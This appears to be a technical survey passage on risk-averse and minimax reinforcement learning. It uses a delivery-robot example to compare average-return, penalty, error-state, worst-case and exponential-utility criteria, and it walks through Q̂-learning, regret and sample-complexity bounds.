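# Risk-averse and minimax reinforcement learning: planning for the worst transition and what it costs

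## Deciding whether the average return is the right objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The usual aim is the highest average total reward. In risk-averse reinforcement learning, the agent accepts a lower average to make disasters rarer or milder. The most cautious form uses the minimax criterion, under which the agent judges each way of acting by the worst result that has a non-zero probability.

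Criticism of the average return as an objective is not new. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a guide to decisions and that most researchers in the field had ignored the problem. (Heger minimised costs, so the worst case there is the highest total cost, which corresponds to the lowest total reward.) Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took their main example from finance, where an investor wants high returns but also limited exposure to a falling market. *R2L* (2025) makes the same criticism in general terms, that the expected return does not account for how much outcomes vary.

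For many tasks, the average return is still the right thing to maximise, and caution would only reduce it.

### The decision problem and its standard solution

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a,s′) for that move. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards don't depend on earlier states or actions. A transition is nondeterministic if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

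One run of a policy yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. Because transitions are nondeterministic, R varies from run to run. A risk-neutral agent looks only at its average. The average return from state s under policy π is the value V^π(s), and the Q-value is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π:

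Q^π(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

For the best possible policy, the value of the next state is simply the Q-value of the best action there. This gives the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′) ]

An agent that knows Q∗ acts optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. If the probabilities are known, the agent can find Q∗ by starting with any table of Q-values, computing the right-hand side of the equation for Q∗, replacing the table with the results, and repeating. With γ below 1, each pass shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size, so the table converges to Q∗, the equation's only solution. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the tractability of ordinary decision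 processes to fixed-point equations of this kind. Much of the work on cautious planning tries to determine which criteria still have such an equation.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without the probabilities. After each step the agent computes the temporal difference, the gap between what the step delivered and what the table had predicted:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

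It then moves the estimate by a fraction η of that gap, the step size:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + ηδ

A negative δ means that a step turned out worse than predicted. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to Q∗. The temporal differences then average zero for each state and action, although single steps still turn out better or worse than predicted.

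### The delivery example

A robot at a depot has one parcel to deliver. It can take a short path along a ledge, take a longer detour, or stay where it is.

| Action | Usual outcome | Bad outcome | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | +10 with probability 0.95 | −20 with probability 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Detour | +6 with probability 0.999 | −1 with probability 0.001 | 5.993 |
| Stay | 0 for certain | none | 0 |

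The bad outcome is a fall on the ledge and a late parcel on the detour. Each run lasts one step, so the return equals the reward and γ has no effect. The Q-value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 for the ledge and 0.999 × 6 − 0.001 × 1 = 5.993 for the detour. A risk-neutral agent therefore chooses the ledge, whose Q-value is higher by 2.507.

Q-learning reaches the same answer. Once its estimate for the ledge is 8.5, a safe crossing produces a temporal difference of +1.5 and a fall produces one of −28.5. With nineteen safe crossings for every fall, these differences cancel, so the estimate stays at 8.5 on average.

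### When losses average out

Suppose the robot makes this delivery 100 times and the 20 points lost in a fall already include the repair. With k falls, the ledge earns 1000 − 30k points, while the detour earns at most 600. The ledge earns more unless the robot falls 14 times or more, which happens in roughly one series of 100 trips in 2,000. An operator who cares about the total but chooses the detour gives up about 250 points per series to avoid that rare outcome.

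If the robot makes only one trip, gains from other trips can't offset a loss. It returns with either 10 or −20, never the average of 8.5, so an owner can reasonably prefer a nearly certain 6. Neuneier and Mihatsch also argue that a single run may fall far below the mean, and that this shortfall is what matters in some applications.

Repeating a task makes the average return a good objective only if the agent survives to repeat it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per parcel and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and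 make no further deliveries.

This example is less damaging to the average than it looks. The 89 points are an average per trip. If the model contains a "destroyed" state with no rewards after it, ordinary risk-neutral planning counts the lost deliveries as well. With γ as the discount per trip, taking the direct route for ever is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and taking the safe route for ever is worth 80/(1 − γ). The safe route is worth more as soon as γ exceeds about 0.92. The same calculation for the ledge, with a fall that also ends all later trips, makes the detour better once γ exceeds about 0.89. So when one loss ends the task, the thing to check first is whether the model says so. An agent that is still reckless after that may simply have too short a horizon. (Baumann and colleagues list the proper treatment of the discount factor as an open question.)

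Their other example is harder to repair. A player starts with 100 units and repeatedly stakes a share of current wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40%. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% per round, so it maximises expected value at every horizon. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. Over more rounds, the mean depends on an ever smaller fraction of players who win enormous amounts, while almost every player loses nearly everything.

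In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann and colleagues attribute the problem to the game being non-ergodic, which means that the average over many runs differs from the average over one long run. They report that agents trained on the game with PPO, a widely used algorithm, lost less than the player who stakes everything but still lost money. Maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead means staking a quarter of it each time, so that a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125.

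The parcel rewards add up rather than multiply, so over many trips along the ledge the average reward per trip approaches its expected value, as long as the robot can keep making them. All of this assumes that the true fall probability is 0.05.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about an action's result has two sources, which call for different remedies. One is chance, since the robot may slip even if everyone knows the odds exactly, and the other is ignorance of the odds. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a thesis, uses the standard names, aleatoric uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance, and the standard test of whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the distinction in terms of the dangers an agent faces. The agent can avoid some dangers once it understands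 its world, but an action with a random result can always turn out badly.

Suppose the fall probability of 0.05 was estimated from 20 test crossings with one fall. The ledge has a better average return than the detour only if the true probability is below about 0.134. If it were 0.15, 20 crossings would still produce one fall or none about 18% of the time, so the test is weak evidence against a probability that high. A thousand crossings with 50 falls would show that the probability is below the threshold, but each crossing would still carry about a 5% risk of falling.

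Over 100 trips, good and bad luck cancel out, but an error in the estimated probability affects every trip. If the true probability is 0.2, the ledge averages 4 points instead of 8.5, the detour would have been better, and more trips only make the loss more certain. An operator with a large fleet can therefore worry less about chance, but still has every reason to worry about errors in the model.

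Benyamine and colleagues note that a policy's performance can deteriorate severely when the transition probabilities are wrong, and that these probabilities are uncertain in areas such as healthcare and vehicle routing. They treat the unknown probabilities as random quantities. For each possible model, they average the return over chance outcomes, then apply a measure of risk to the spread of those averages. Robust methods instead plan for the worst model in an uncertainty set, which is the collection of models that the planner considers possible. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) roughly distinguishes risk-sensitive learning, which addresses preferences over uncertain outcomes, from robust learning, which addresses doubts about the transitions.

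The choice of criterion depends on how often the decision recurs, whether the agent can carry on after a loss, and how reliable the probabilities are. An operator who makes many trips, can recover from a loss on any of them, and has well-measured odds should maximise the average return.

### A larger penalty on the bad outcome

Before changing the criterion, a designer can try changing the rewards. If the penalty for a fall is x points, the ledge's average return is 9.5 − 0.05x, which drops below the detour's 5.993 when x exceeds 70.14. Raising the penalty from 20 to just over 70 is therefore enough to make an ordinary risk-neutral agent take the detour, with no change to its algorithm.

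If a fall does cost 70, this only corrects the model. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests that such corrections are often overdue. Its test compares a risky action with doing nothing and finds the probability of disaster at which the reward function rates the two equally. The calculation was possible for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway higher than leaving the car parked. The other two set limits on the crash rate, but none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. In the delivery example, with a fall cost of 20, the ledge scores above staying put until the chance of falling reaches one in three. With a cost of 70, the limit is one in eight.

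Suppose instead that the actual loss from a fall is 20, and the designer sets the penalty to 70 to make the agent careful. Neuneier and Mihatsch object that punishing large losses more heavily requires "a significant amount of prior knowledge", and this example supports them. To arrive at 70, the designer has to know the probability of a fall and the reward for taking the detour, which is enough to choose the route by hand. With a fall probability of 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed about 390, and with 0.001, nearly 4,000.

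Some researchers have tried to derive a sufficient penalty from more general facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large the penalty for an unsafe state must be for every safe action to have a higher Q-value than every unsafe one, given a limit on how many steps can pass between an unsafe action and the disaster. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the width of the reward range by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to the end of a run and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. For the ledge and the detour alone, that gives 30 × 1/0.05 = 600. The paper presents this formula as an exact threshold, but a penalty of 70 is enough in this case; 600 is needed to guarantee safety whatever the rewards on the two routes. C is again the fall probability, so the formula still requires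 some of the same prior knowledge.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues address this by having the agent estimate the penalty from its own value estimates as it learns. They also measured the effect of penalty size in a small grid world with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more deaths in the lava, but large ones slowed learning. In driving, a related concern is that an agent facing a heavy crash penalty will learn never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

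Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that the usual risk-averse preferences over returns, such as preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, do not in general correspond to any reward on states and actions, so adjusting the penalty cannot always capture them. Suppose there are two deliveries and the owner minds a bad total. How much a fall on the second trip hurts then depends on what the first trip earned, and the reward for the current step cannot depend on that unless the state includes the running total. The one-step delivery example avoids this difficulty, which makes the penalty method look somewhat better than it is. Skalse and Abate also show that for any fixed rule from states to actions, some reward function makes that rule optimal, so a designer who already knows that the detour is right can always find rewards that produce it.

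The objection that penalties require prior knowledge is weaker than it first appears, because setting a risk parameter requires some too. In Neuneier and Mihatsch's own method, someone has to set κ, the parameter that gives negative surprises more weight. They tried several values on an artificial stock market and looked at the resulting policies. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) adds that there is no explicit formula for the influence of κ on the value function. A penalty is at least measured in points, which a designer can compare with a repair bill. But someone has to identify each bad outcome in advance and assign it a penalty, while a general risk parameter acts on any shortfall, including ones that nobody thought of.

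### Risk as the probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki instead define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering an error state, which is a state they mark as undesirable and which ends the run. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return measures the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to put the explosion on the same scale, for instance when lives are at stake. The agent therefore maximises the average return subject to a limit ω on the risk.

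In the delivery example, if the fall is the only error state, the ledge has a risk of 0.05 and the other two actions have none. Any risk limit below 0.05 rules out the ledge, and the detour is the better of the two remaining actions.

Geibel and Wysotzki learn such a policy by maximising ξV − ρ, where V is the average return, ρ the risk and ξ a weight. They start at ξ = 0, where only the risk counts, and raise ξ step by step until the risk exceeds ω. On the delivery problem, the agent keeps taking the detour until ξ reaches 0.05/2.507, about 0.02. They also show that, if return and risk use the same discount factor, a given ξ is equivalent to an extra penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Here the extra penalty is about 50 points, which added to the original 20 gives the same 70 as before. The mathematics is the same as when the designer sets the penalty directly, but now the designer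 states an acceptable probability of falling and the algorithm finds the corresponding penalty.

Limiting the probability of entering an error state suits problems where the danger is a condition of the system rather than a low score, and where an engineer or regulator can name a tolerable probability. One of Geibel and Wysotzki's test problems is a feed tank whose level and concentrations must stay within fixed bounds. Another is a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges. They point out that every policy on the grid has the same worst-case outcome, so a worst-case criterion cannot distinguish careful policies from careless ones. Variance does not help either, since a policy that heads straight for the error states need not have a more variable return than one that heads for the goal. With the limit ω set at 0.13, the policy with the highest average value (0.46) exceeded the limit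 from two starting squares. The policy with the least risk stayed below the limit from every square outside the error states, with an average value of 0.442.

The definition fits badly when losses differ in size, because a fall with a loss of 20 counts the same as one with a loss of 2,000. It also leaves out runs that go steadily wrong without reaching an error state, so an investor who loses a little every day would count as having taken no risk.

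## Computing and learning a policy for the worst transition

The minimax criterion ranks policies by their worst possible return, so it accounts for the size of a loss and for a slow decline that never reaches an error state. It needs neither a penalty nor a list of error states. Heger introduced the criterion to reinforcement learning with two methods for finding the best policy under it. One is a planning method for an agent that knows which transitions can occur, and the other is a counterpart to Q-learning for an agent that doesn't.

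### The minimax equation and value iteration

The Bellman optimality equation for the average return weights each next state by its probability. The minimax version keeps only the worst one:

Q̂(s,a) = min { r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′) : P(s′|s,a) > 0 }

The hat marks a worst-case value, and the minimum is over every possible next state s′. The maximum over actions stays because the agent still chooses its actions. Planning with this equation is like playing against an opponent who sees the agent's action and then picks the most damaging possible next state.

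Value iteration solves the equation in much the same way as before:

1. Fill a table with any starting values, for instance zero for every state and action.
2. For each state, look up the highest value in the table. This is what the state is worth if the agent acts well from there.
3. For each state and action, go through the next states that can follow, add the reward for the move to γ times the worth of the next state, and keep the lowest result.
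4. Replace the table with these results and return to step 2, until the values hardly change.

The error shrinks by a factor of γ with every pass, as it does for the average return. Once the table has converged, the agent takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state.

Taking the worst next state at every step also gives the worst return over a whole run. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write out this equality for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It holds because any sequence of possible transitions is a possible run, so the worst transitions can all occur in the same run. The average return over the worst 5% of runs, a milder criterion, does not break up into steps in this way.

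In the delivery example, one pass is enough because nothing follows the first reward. The worst-case values are −20 for the ledge, −1 for the detour and 0 for staying, so the robot stays at the depot. On average, it earns 8.5 points less per trip than it would by taking the ledge. It rejects the detour, which earns 6 points on 999 trips out of 1,000, because the remaining trip loses one point.

### Why only the possibility of a transition matters

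The minimax equation uses a transition's probability only to check whether it exceeds zero. Coraluppi and Marcus, in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point about whole runs, where it matters only whether a run's probability is zero. (They minimise costs, so their worst case is the highest total cost.) If better boots cut the robot's chance of a fall from 0.05 to one in a billion, the ledge would still be worth −20. Its value would rise to 10, making it the best action, only if the chance of a fall were exactly zero.

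Errors in the estimated transition probabilities therefore don't affect the minimax policy, as long as the model correctly identifies which transitions are possible. The policy is the same whether the true chance of a fall is 0.05 or 0.2. An engineer who can't estimate the odds of a pump failing can still use the method by including failure as a possible outcome.

The list of possible outcomes is harder to draw up than it sounds, though. If the designer includes everything that physics allows, such as lightning striking the robot at the depot, most actions have the same terrible worst case. If the designer leaves out the lightning as too unlikely, they are still judging probability, but as a yes-or-no decision made before planning starts.

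Doubt about the model can lead to the same equation. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plans for the worst model within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of its best estimate. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Moving all the probability onto a next state that originally had probability p takes a divergence of log(1/p). If the set of models extends at least to log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the estimated model, the worst model can send the agent to the worst next state every time, and the robust problem becomes the minimax one. This happens at a divergence of about 3.0 for the ledge and about 6.9 for the detour, where minimax planning treats a probability of 0.001 as if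 it might really be 1.

### A corridor in which every policy ties

Planning for the worst can also give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose the robot is in a corridor that takes ten steps to cross, and it gets 10 points for reaching the far end and nothing before that. In each square it can move forward or wait. A move fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the robot where it was, and γ is 0.99.

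A risk-neutral agent keeps moving. It needs 10.1 moves on average and earns an average return of about 9.13, compared with 9.14 if moves never failed.

Under the minimax criterion, the worst result of a move is that the robot stays in the same square. This can happen on every move, so in the worst case a robot that always moves forward never leaves its square and earns 0, as does a robot that always waits. Every action in every square therefore has the same value, the choice among them is arbitrary, and standing still forever is an optimal policy.

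The goal never affects the values that value iteration computes. If the table starts at zero, the first pass returns zeros. If it starts at 10 everywhere, every entry falls to 9.9 on the first pass, to 9.801 on the second, and so on towards 0, with moving and waiting equal on every pass.

The run that determines all this is extremely unlikely. Ten failures in the first ten moves have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and an endless string of failures has probability zero. The criterion still effectively counts this endless string, because any finite string of failures is possible, and a long enough one brings the return arbitrarily close to 0.

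Penalizing the robot one point for every step instead of rewarding it at the end wouldn't help. Each action would then have a worst-case return of −100, the discounted sum of the penalties if the robot never arrives. The same problem can arise outside the corridor example. Du and colleagues motivate a milder criterion with an unmanned helicopter that may, at any moment, fail to take the scheduled action. The minimax criterion allows it to fail at every moment, so no policy can have a higher value than never responding at all.

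The designer can break the tie by choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one with a high average return. The designer can also change the model so that moves can fail at most twice in a run, which requires the state to include a count of failures. The worst case is then an arrival on the twelfth move, worth 8.95, and waiting would lower that value, so the robot sets off. However, the model ignores runs with three or more failures in the first twelve moves, which have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Ignoring them seems reasonable here, but the cutoff for what is too unlikely to consider again comes from the designer rather than the criterion.

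### Q̂-learning

An agent that doesn't know which transitions are possible has to find out by trying. Heger's Q̂-learning keeps a table of worst-case values and updates one entry after every step:

Q̂(s,a) ← min { Q̂(s,a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′) }

The second term in the braces is the target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the state just reached. The target replaces the current entry only if it is lower. Heger stated the rule for costs, with the maximum and minimum swapped, and *Learning to avoid risky actions* (Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) gives a version for rewards.

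Ordinary Q-learning needs a step size to average good and bad results. Q̂-learning doesn't, because it estimates a minimum, which a single bad result can determine.

Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 10 for each of its three actions and always takes the one with the highest estimate. A safe crossing of the ledge gives a target of 10 and changes nothing. The first fall gives a target of −20, and the robot never takes the ledge again. One trip by the detour then lowers that estimate to 6, and one day at the depot lowers the estimate for staying to 0. The robot returns to the detour until the first late parcel lowers the detour's estimate to −1, and from then on it stays at the depot. By that point it has made, on average, 20 trips along the ledge and 1,000 by the detour. It needed no random exploration because the high starting estimates led it to try each action.

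The starting values have to be optimistic (no lower than the true worst-case values) because estimates can fall but never rise. If the ledge started at −50, no experience on it could correct the estimate, because every target would be higher. When the true values are unknown, the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ is always high enough.

The proof of convergence is short when the initial values are optimistic. As long as every entry is at or above its true value, so is every target, and no update can push an entry below its true value. The entries never rise and are bounded below, so they converge. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it meets every possible next state repeatedly, so no entry can converge to a value above the target from its worst next state. The only table that meets this condition without falling below the true values is the solution of the minimax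 equation. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, obtained convergence from a much more general theorem that covers ordinary decision processes, two-player games and worst-case planning.

### Bad data and real disasters

The same one-way rule makes Q̂-learning vulnerable to a single false reading. Suppose a faulty sensor once reports −100 while the robot stands at the depot. The estimate for staying drops to −100 and remains there, whatever the robot observes later. In Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the same reading would move the estimate from 0 to −10, and 50 correct readings would bring it back to about −0.05. The false value can also spread to earlier states, but only if it belonged to the best action in its state, because the target uses the maximum over actions.

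Measurement noise in the rewards causes a milder form of the problem. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of 1,000 readings lies about 3.2 points below the true value, and the lowest of a million about 4.9 points below it. The estimates therefore keep falling as the agent keeps learning. They also fail to rise when the environment becomes safer. If somebody puts a railing along the ledge, the robot's estimate stays the same because the old fall still sets the value.

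The agent could wait for a second bad reading before lowering an estimate, but it would then have to experience a real bad outcome, such as falling off a ledge, twice before the estimate changed.

The rule's other weakness is that Q̂-learning can't account for a disaster until one has occurred during learning. In the example above, the agent kept using the ledge because it hadn't fallen yet. So although the method is meant to find the most cautious policy, it takes risks while learning. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a fall does no harm, but hardly in a chemical plant.

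Prior knowledge is easy to use here, though. The starting values only have to be at or above the true worst case, so an engineer who knows that the robot can lose 20 points on the ledge can set that starting value to −20. The robot then never tries the ledge. The engineer doesn't need to estimate the probability of a fall, and if the engineer misses some danger, the robot can still learn about it from experience.

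### Less pessimistic rules

Gaskett (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control*, proposed a compromise in which the agent is pessimistic about its own next action. The rest of the update is ordinary Q-learning, with a step size, but the target becomes

r + γ [ (1 − w) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + w minₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

where w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 this is Q-learning. As w increases, the agent values a state more and more by what would happen if it took the worst action there, as though something might wrest the controls from it.

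The update still averages over next states, so probabilities matter again. In the corridor, the robot walks forward at any w below 1, since a failed move counts for only 1% of the average. In the delivery example, no action follows the first one, so w has no effect and the robot takes the ledge even at w = 1. Gaskett's rule protects the agent from states where a wrong move would be harmful, but not from bad luck on a move it has already chosen.

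Malfaz and Salichs deal with bad luck directly. Their example is a person who likes mushrooms and is then poisoned by one. On average, mushrooms are still a good meal, and an agent that learns averages will go on eating them. Their agent learns two tables side by side, an ordinary Q-table and a worst-case table updated by the Q̂ rule, and chooses actions by a mixture:

w Q(s,a) + (1 − w) Q̂(s,a)

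They call w the daring factor. In the delivery example, the mixture's value is 28.5w − 20 for the ledge, 6.993w − 1 for the detour, and 0 for staying at the depot. The robot stays if w is below 0.143, takes the detour if w is between 0.143 and 0.883, and takes the ledge above that. Unlike the pure minimax rule, the mixture selects the detour over a wide range of w.

Their full rule applies the mixture only to actions whose worst case falls below a limit the user sets. With a limit of −10, the detour's possible loss of one point no longer counts against it. The robot then takes the detour for any w up to 0.912 and never stays at home. For this problem, the limit helps more than the mixing. It is also easier to set, since an operator can usually name a loss too small to worry about.

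Keeping two tables lets the operator change w at any time without retraining the agent. But in tasks with more than one step, the mixture has no clear meaning as a forecast. The Q-table assumes that the agent will follow the risk-neutral policy after the current action, and the worst-case table assumes that it will follow the minimax policy, but an agent that acts on the mixture will generally follow neither policy.

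The minimax criterion is an extreme case of other criteria. Coraluppi and Marcus prove this for exponential utility on tasks of fixed length, and Neuneier and Mihatsch's criterion also approaches minimax as its parameter κ goes to 1.

### How long it takes to learn the worst case

Du and colleagues call the minimax problem Worst Path reinforcement learning and ask how much an agent loses while it learns. The agent plays a series of episodes of H steps each, and every step earns a known, undiscounted reward between 0 and 1. They measure the loss as regret, which is the best achievable worst-case return minus the worst-case return of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes.

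The MaxWP algorithm records every next state seen after each action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, valuing each action at its reward plus the value of the worst recorded next state. It then plays the actions with the highest values and, after the episode, adds any new transitions to the record.

A transition the agent has not yet seen can make an action look better than it is, but never worse. If an overrated action looks best, the agent takes it and gets more chances to see the missing transition. If no overrated action looks better than the right one, the agent is already behaving optimally. So the algorithm needs no separate exploration bonus.

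The regret bound for MaxWP contains, for every state and action, a term of the form

H / (v × p)

Here p is the probability of the rarest next state after that action, and v is the smallest nonzero probability, under any policy, of reaching the state and taking the action at least once in an episode. Discovering the rarest transition takes about 1/(v × p) episodes, and the loss in each is at most H. Du and colleagues add up these terms and multiply by a logarithmic factor that makes the bound hold with high probability.

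The number of episodes doesn't appear in the bound, so the regret stops growing at some point. For the milder criterion in the same paper, which averages over the worst fraction α of next states at each step, the bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The bounds differ because estimating an average, even over bad outcomes, requires estimating probabilities, and those estimates always retain some error. For the worst case, the agent only has to know which transitions exist, so it has nothing more to learn once it has seen them all. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same factor of 1/(v × p), so no algorithm can avoid waiting for the rare transitions.

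In the Q̂-learning example, each trip the robot takes along the ledge adds 20 to its regret, because the ledge's worst case is −20 and the best achievable worst case is 0. Each trip by the detour adds 1. The robot takes an average of 20 ledge trips and 1,000 detour trips, so its expected regret is 400 + 1,000 = 1,400. Its regret stops growing after the first late parcel.

However, the robot can earn reward while this kind of regret grows. It earned about 6,160 points on average during those 1,020 trips. Its regret stops growing when it stops delivering, and from then on it earns nothing. The constant bound does show how quickly an agent can find the minimax policy, but it gives no reason to want that policy.

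A related question is how many samples an agent needs if it can request them freely. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their upper bound for the milder criterion contains 1/α² and so becomes useless as α approaches zero, which is why they treat the worst case separately. As Wang and colleagues state the result, the number of samples needed is of order

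|S||A| / p_min

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. No method can improve on that order.

The formula holds because an outcome with probability p occurs about once in 1/p tries, so the agent needs more than 1/p_min samples of each action in each state to be confident of having seen every possible outcome. The robot needs 59 crossings of the ledge to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and 2,995 trips by the detour to have the same chance of seeing a late parcel.

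Unusually, the formula for the worst case contains no accuracy target, because an agent has the exact answer once it has seen every transition, but may be badly wrong if it has missed an important one. For the average return, Wang and colleagues give the order as |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²), where ε is the largest acceptable loss, so halving ε takes four times as many samples. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this gives a million samples for each action in each state, while the formula for the worst case gives a thousand if the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001. These are orders of magnitude without constants, but they suggest that the worst case can take fewer samples to learn. It takes more when disasters are very rare, because an outcome with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion samples to find, but would hardly affect the average unless the loss were huge.

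Knowing when to stop is also hard. Du and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying the best worst-case policy and then ending the search, since the agent cannot tell a next state that doesn't exist from one it hasn't seen yet. A danger with a probability of 0.001 per trip still has a 13.5% chance of not appearing in 2,000 trips by the detour. A designer can use the sample formula to decide when to stop only if they already know a lower limit for p_min, which is itself knowledge about probabilities.

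### The loss from approximate values

All of these methods use a table with an entry for every state and action. For most practical problems the table would be too large, so a neural network or some other approximation replaces it. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, notes that convergence to the optimal values is then no longer guaranteed, so it is important to know how much an agent can lose by acting on values that are somewhat wrong. Researchers had studied this for the average return, and Heger extended the analysis to the minimax criterion.

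The simplest bound of this type takes only a few lines. Suppose that every estimate lies within ε of the true Q̂. The agent picks the action that looks best. That action may be overrated by ε and the truly best one underrated by ε, so a single choice can cost up to 2ε. The agent may make a similar mistake on every later step, where the cost is discounted. The total loss in worst-case return is therefore at most

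2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

Neither an average nor a minimum over next states enlarges the errors in their values, so the argument, like value iteration, also works for the average return. Planning for the worst case instead of the average therefore does not make the agent's decisions more sensitive to a given error in its values.

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 points allows a loss of up to 20 points. In the one-step delivery example, the loss cannot exceed 2ε. The worst-case values of staying and the detour differ by only one point, so an error of just over half a point in each can make the robot choose the detour. That mistake would lower the worst-case return by one point but raise the average return by 5.993 points per trip.

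The bound takes ε as given, and keeping ε small may be harder in the minimax case. When a network lowers its estimate for one state, it usually lowers the estimates for similar states too, and the Q̂ rule cannot raise them again later as ordinary Q-learning can.

### Whether the best action depends on the time

The minimax equation produces a stationary policy, which takes the same action in a given state no matter how many steps have passed. Coraluppi and Marcus write that discounted minimax problems in general have no stationary optimal policy, even with a finite number of states, which appears to contradict this. But later in the same report they give an equation that matches the one above, except that costs and rewards are exchanged, and state that a stationary policy solves it.

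The negative claim applies when the agent cannot see which state it is in and receives only an observation, such as a sensor reading that fits several states. Coraluppi and Marcus repeat the claim directly after their equations for this partially observed case. The agent has to keep one number for each state it might be in. In terms of rewards, this number is the lowest total the agent could have collected so far on a path that ends in that state and fits the observations.

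The best action for a given list can change with time. Suppose the robot is in state A with a total of −5 or in state B with a total of 0, and one last action remains. Action 1 loses no points in A and 10 in B. Action 2 loses 4 points in A and none in B. Early in the run, when discounting multiplies the next reward by 0.9, the worst total is −9 for action 1 and −8.6 for action 2, so action 2 is better. Later, when the factor has shrunk to 0.48, the worst totals are −5 and −6.9, so action 1 is better. The list is the same both times, but the discounted losses have become smaller relative to the existing 5-point gap between A and B. A rule that chooses an action from the list alone, without using the time step, can't get both cases right.

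For this situation, Coraluppi and Marcus suggest planning for a limited number of steps and acting arbitrarily after that. If rewards never exceed 10 points in size and γ is 0.99, a plan of 917 steps comes within 0.1 points of the optimum. The number of lists to consider is finite, unlike in the corresponding risk-neutral problem, but it grows quickly. With three states, three actions and two possible observations, there can be up to 54,432 lists after five steps.

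This difficulty disappears when the agent sees its state. The agent then has only one total to remember, and it adds the same amount to every option. Discounting multiplies all future rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the options. In a given state, the action with the best worst case is therefore the same at step 500 as at step 0.

Coraluppi and Marcus also make their negative claim about exponential utility, where it holds even for an agent that sees its state. Under that criterion, shrinking all future rewards by some factor has the same effect as shrinking the aversion to risk by that factor, so with ordinary discounting the agent becomes less cautious as the run goes on.

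## Using exponential utility to set the degree of risk aversion

The minimax criterion gives an operator nothing to adjust. A milder approach is to average an exponential of the return, so that bad runs weigh more than good ones, and to let a parameter β set how much more. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, brought this idea to sequential decisions. For rewards, their criterion is

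C_β(R) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

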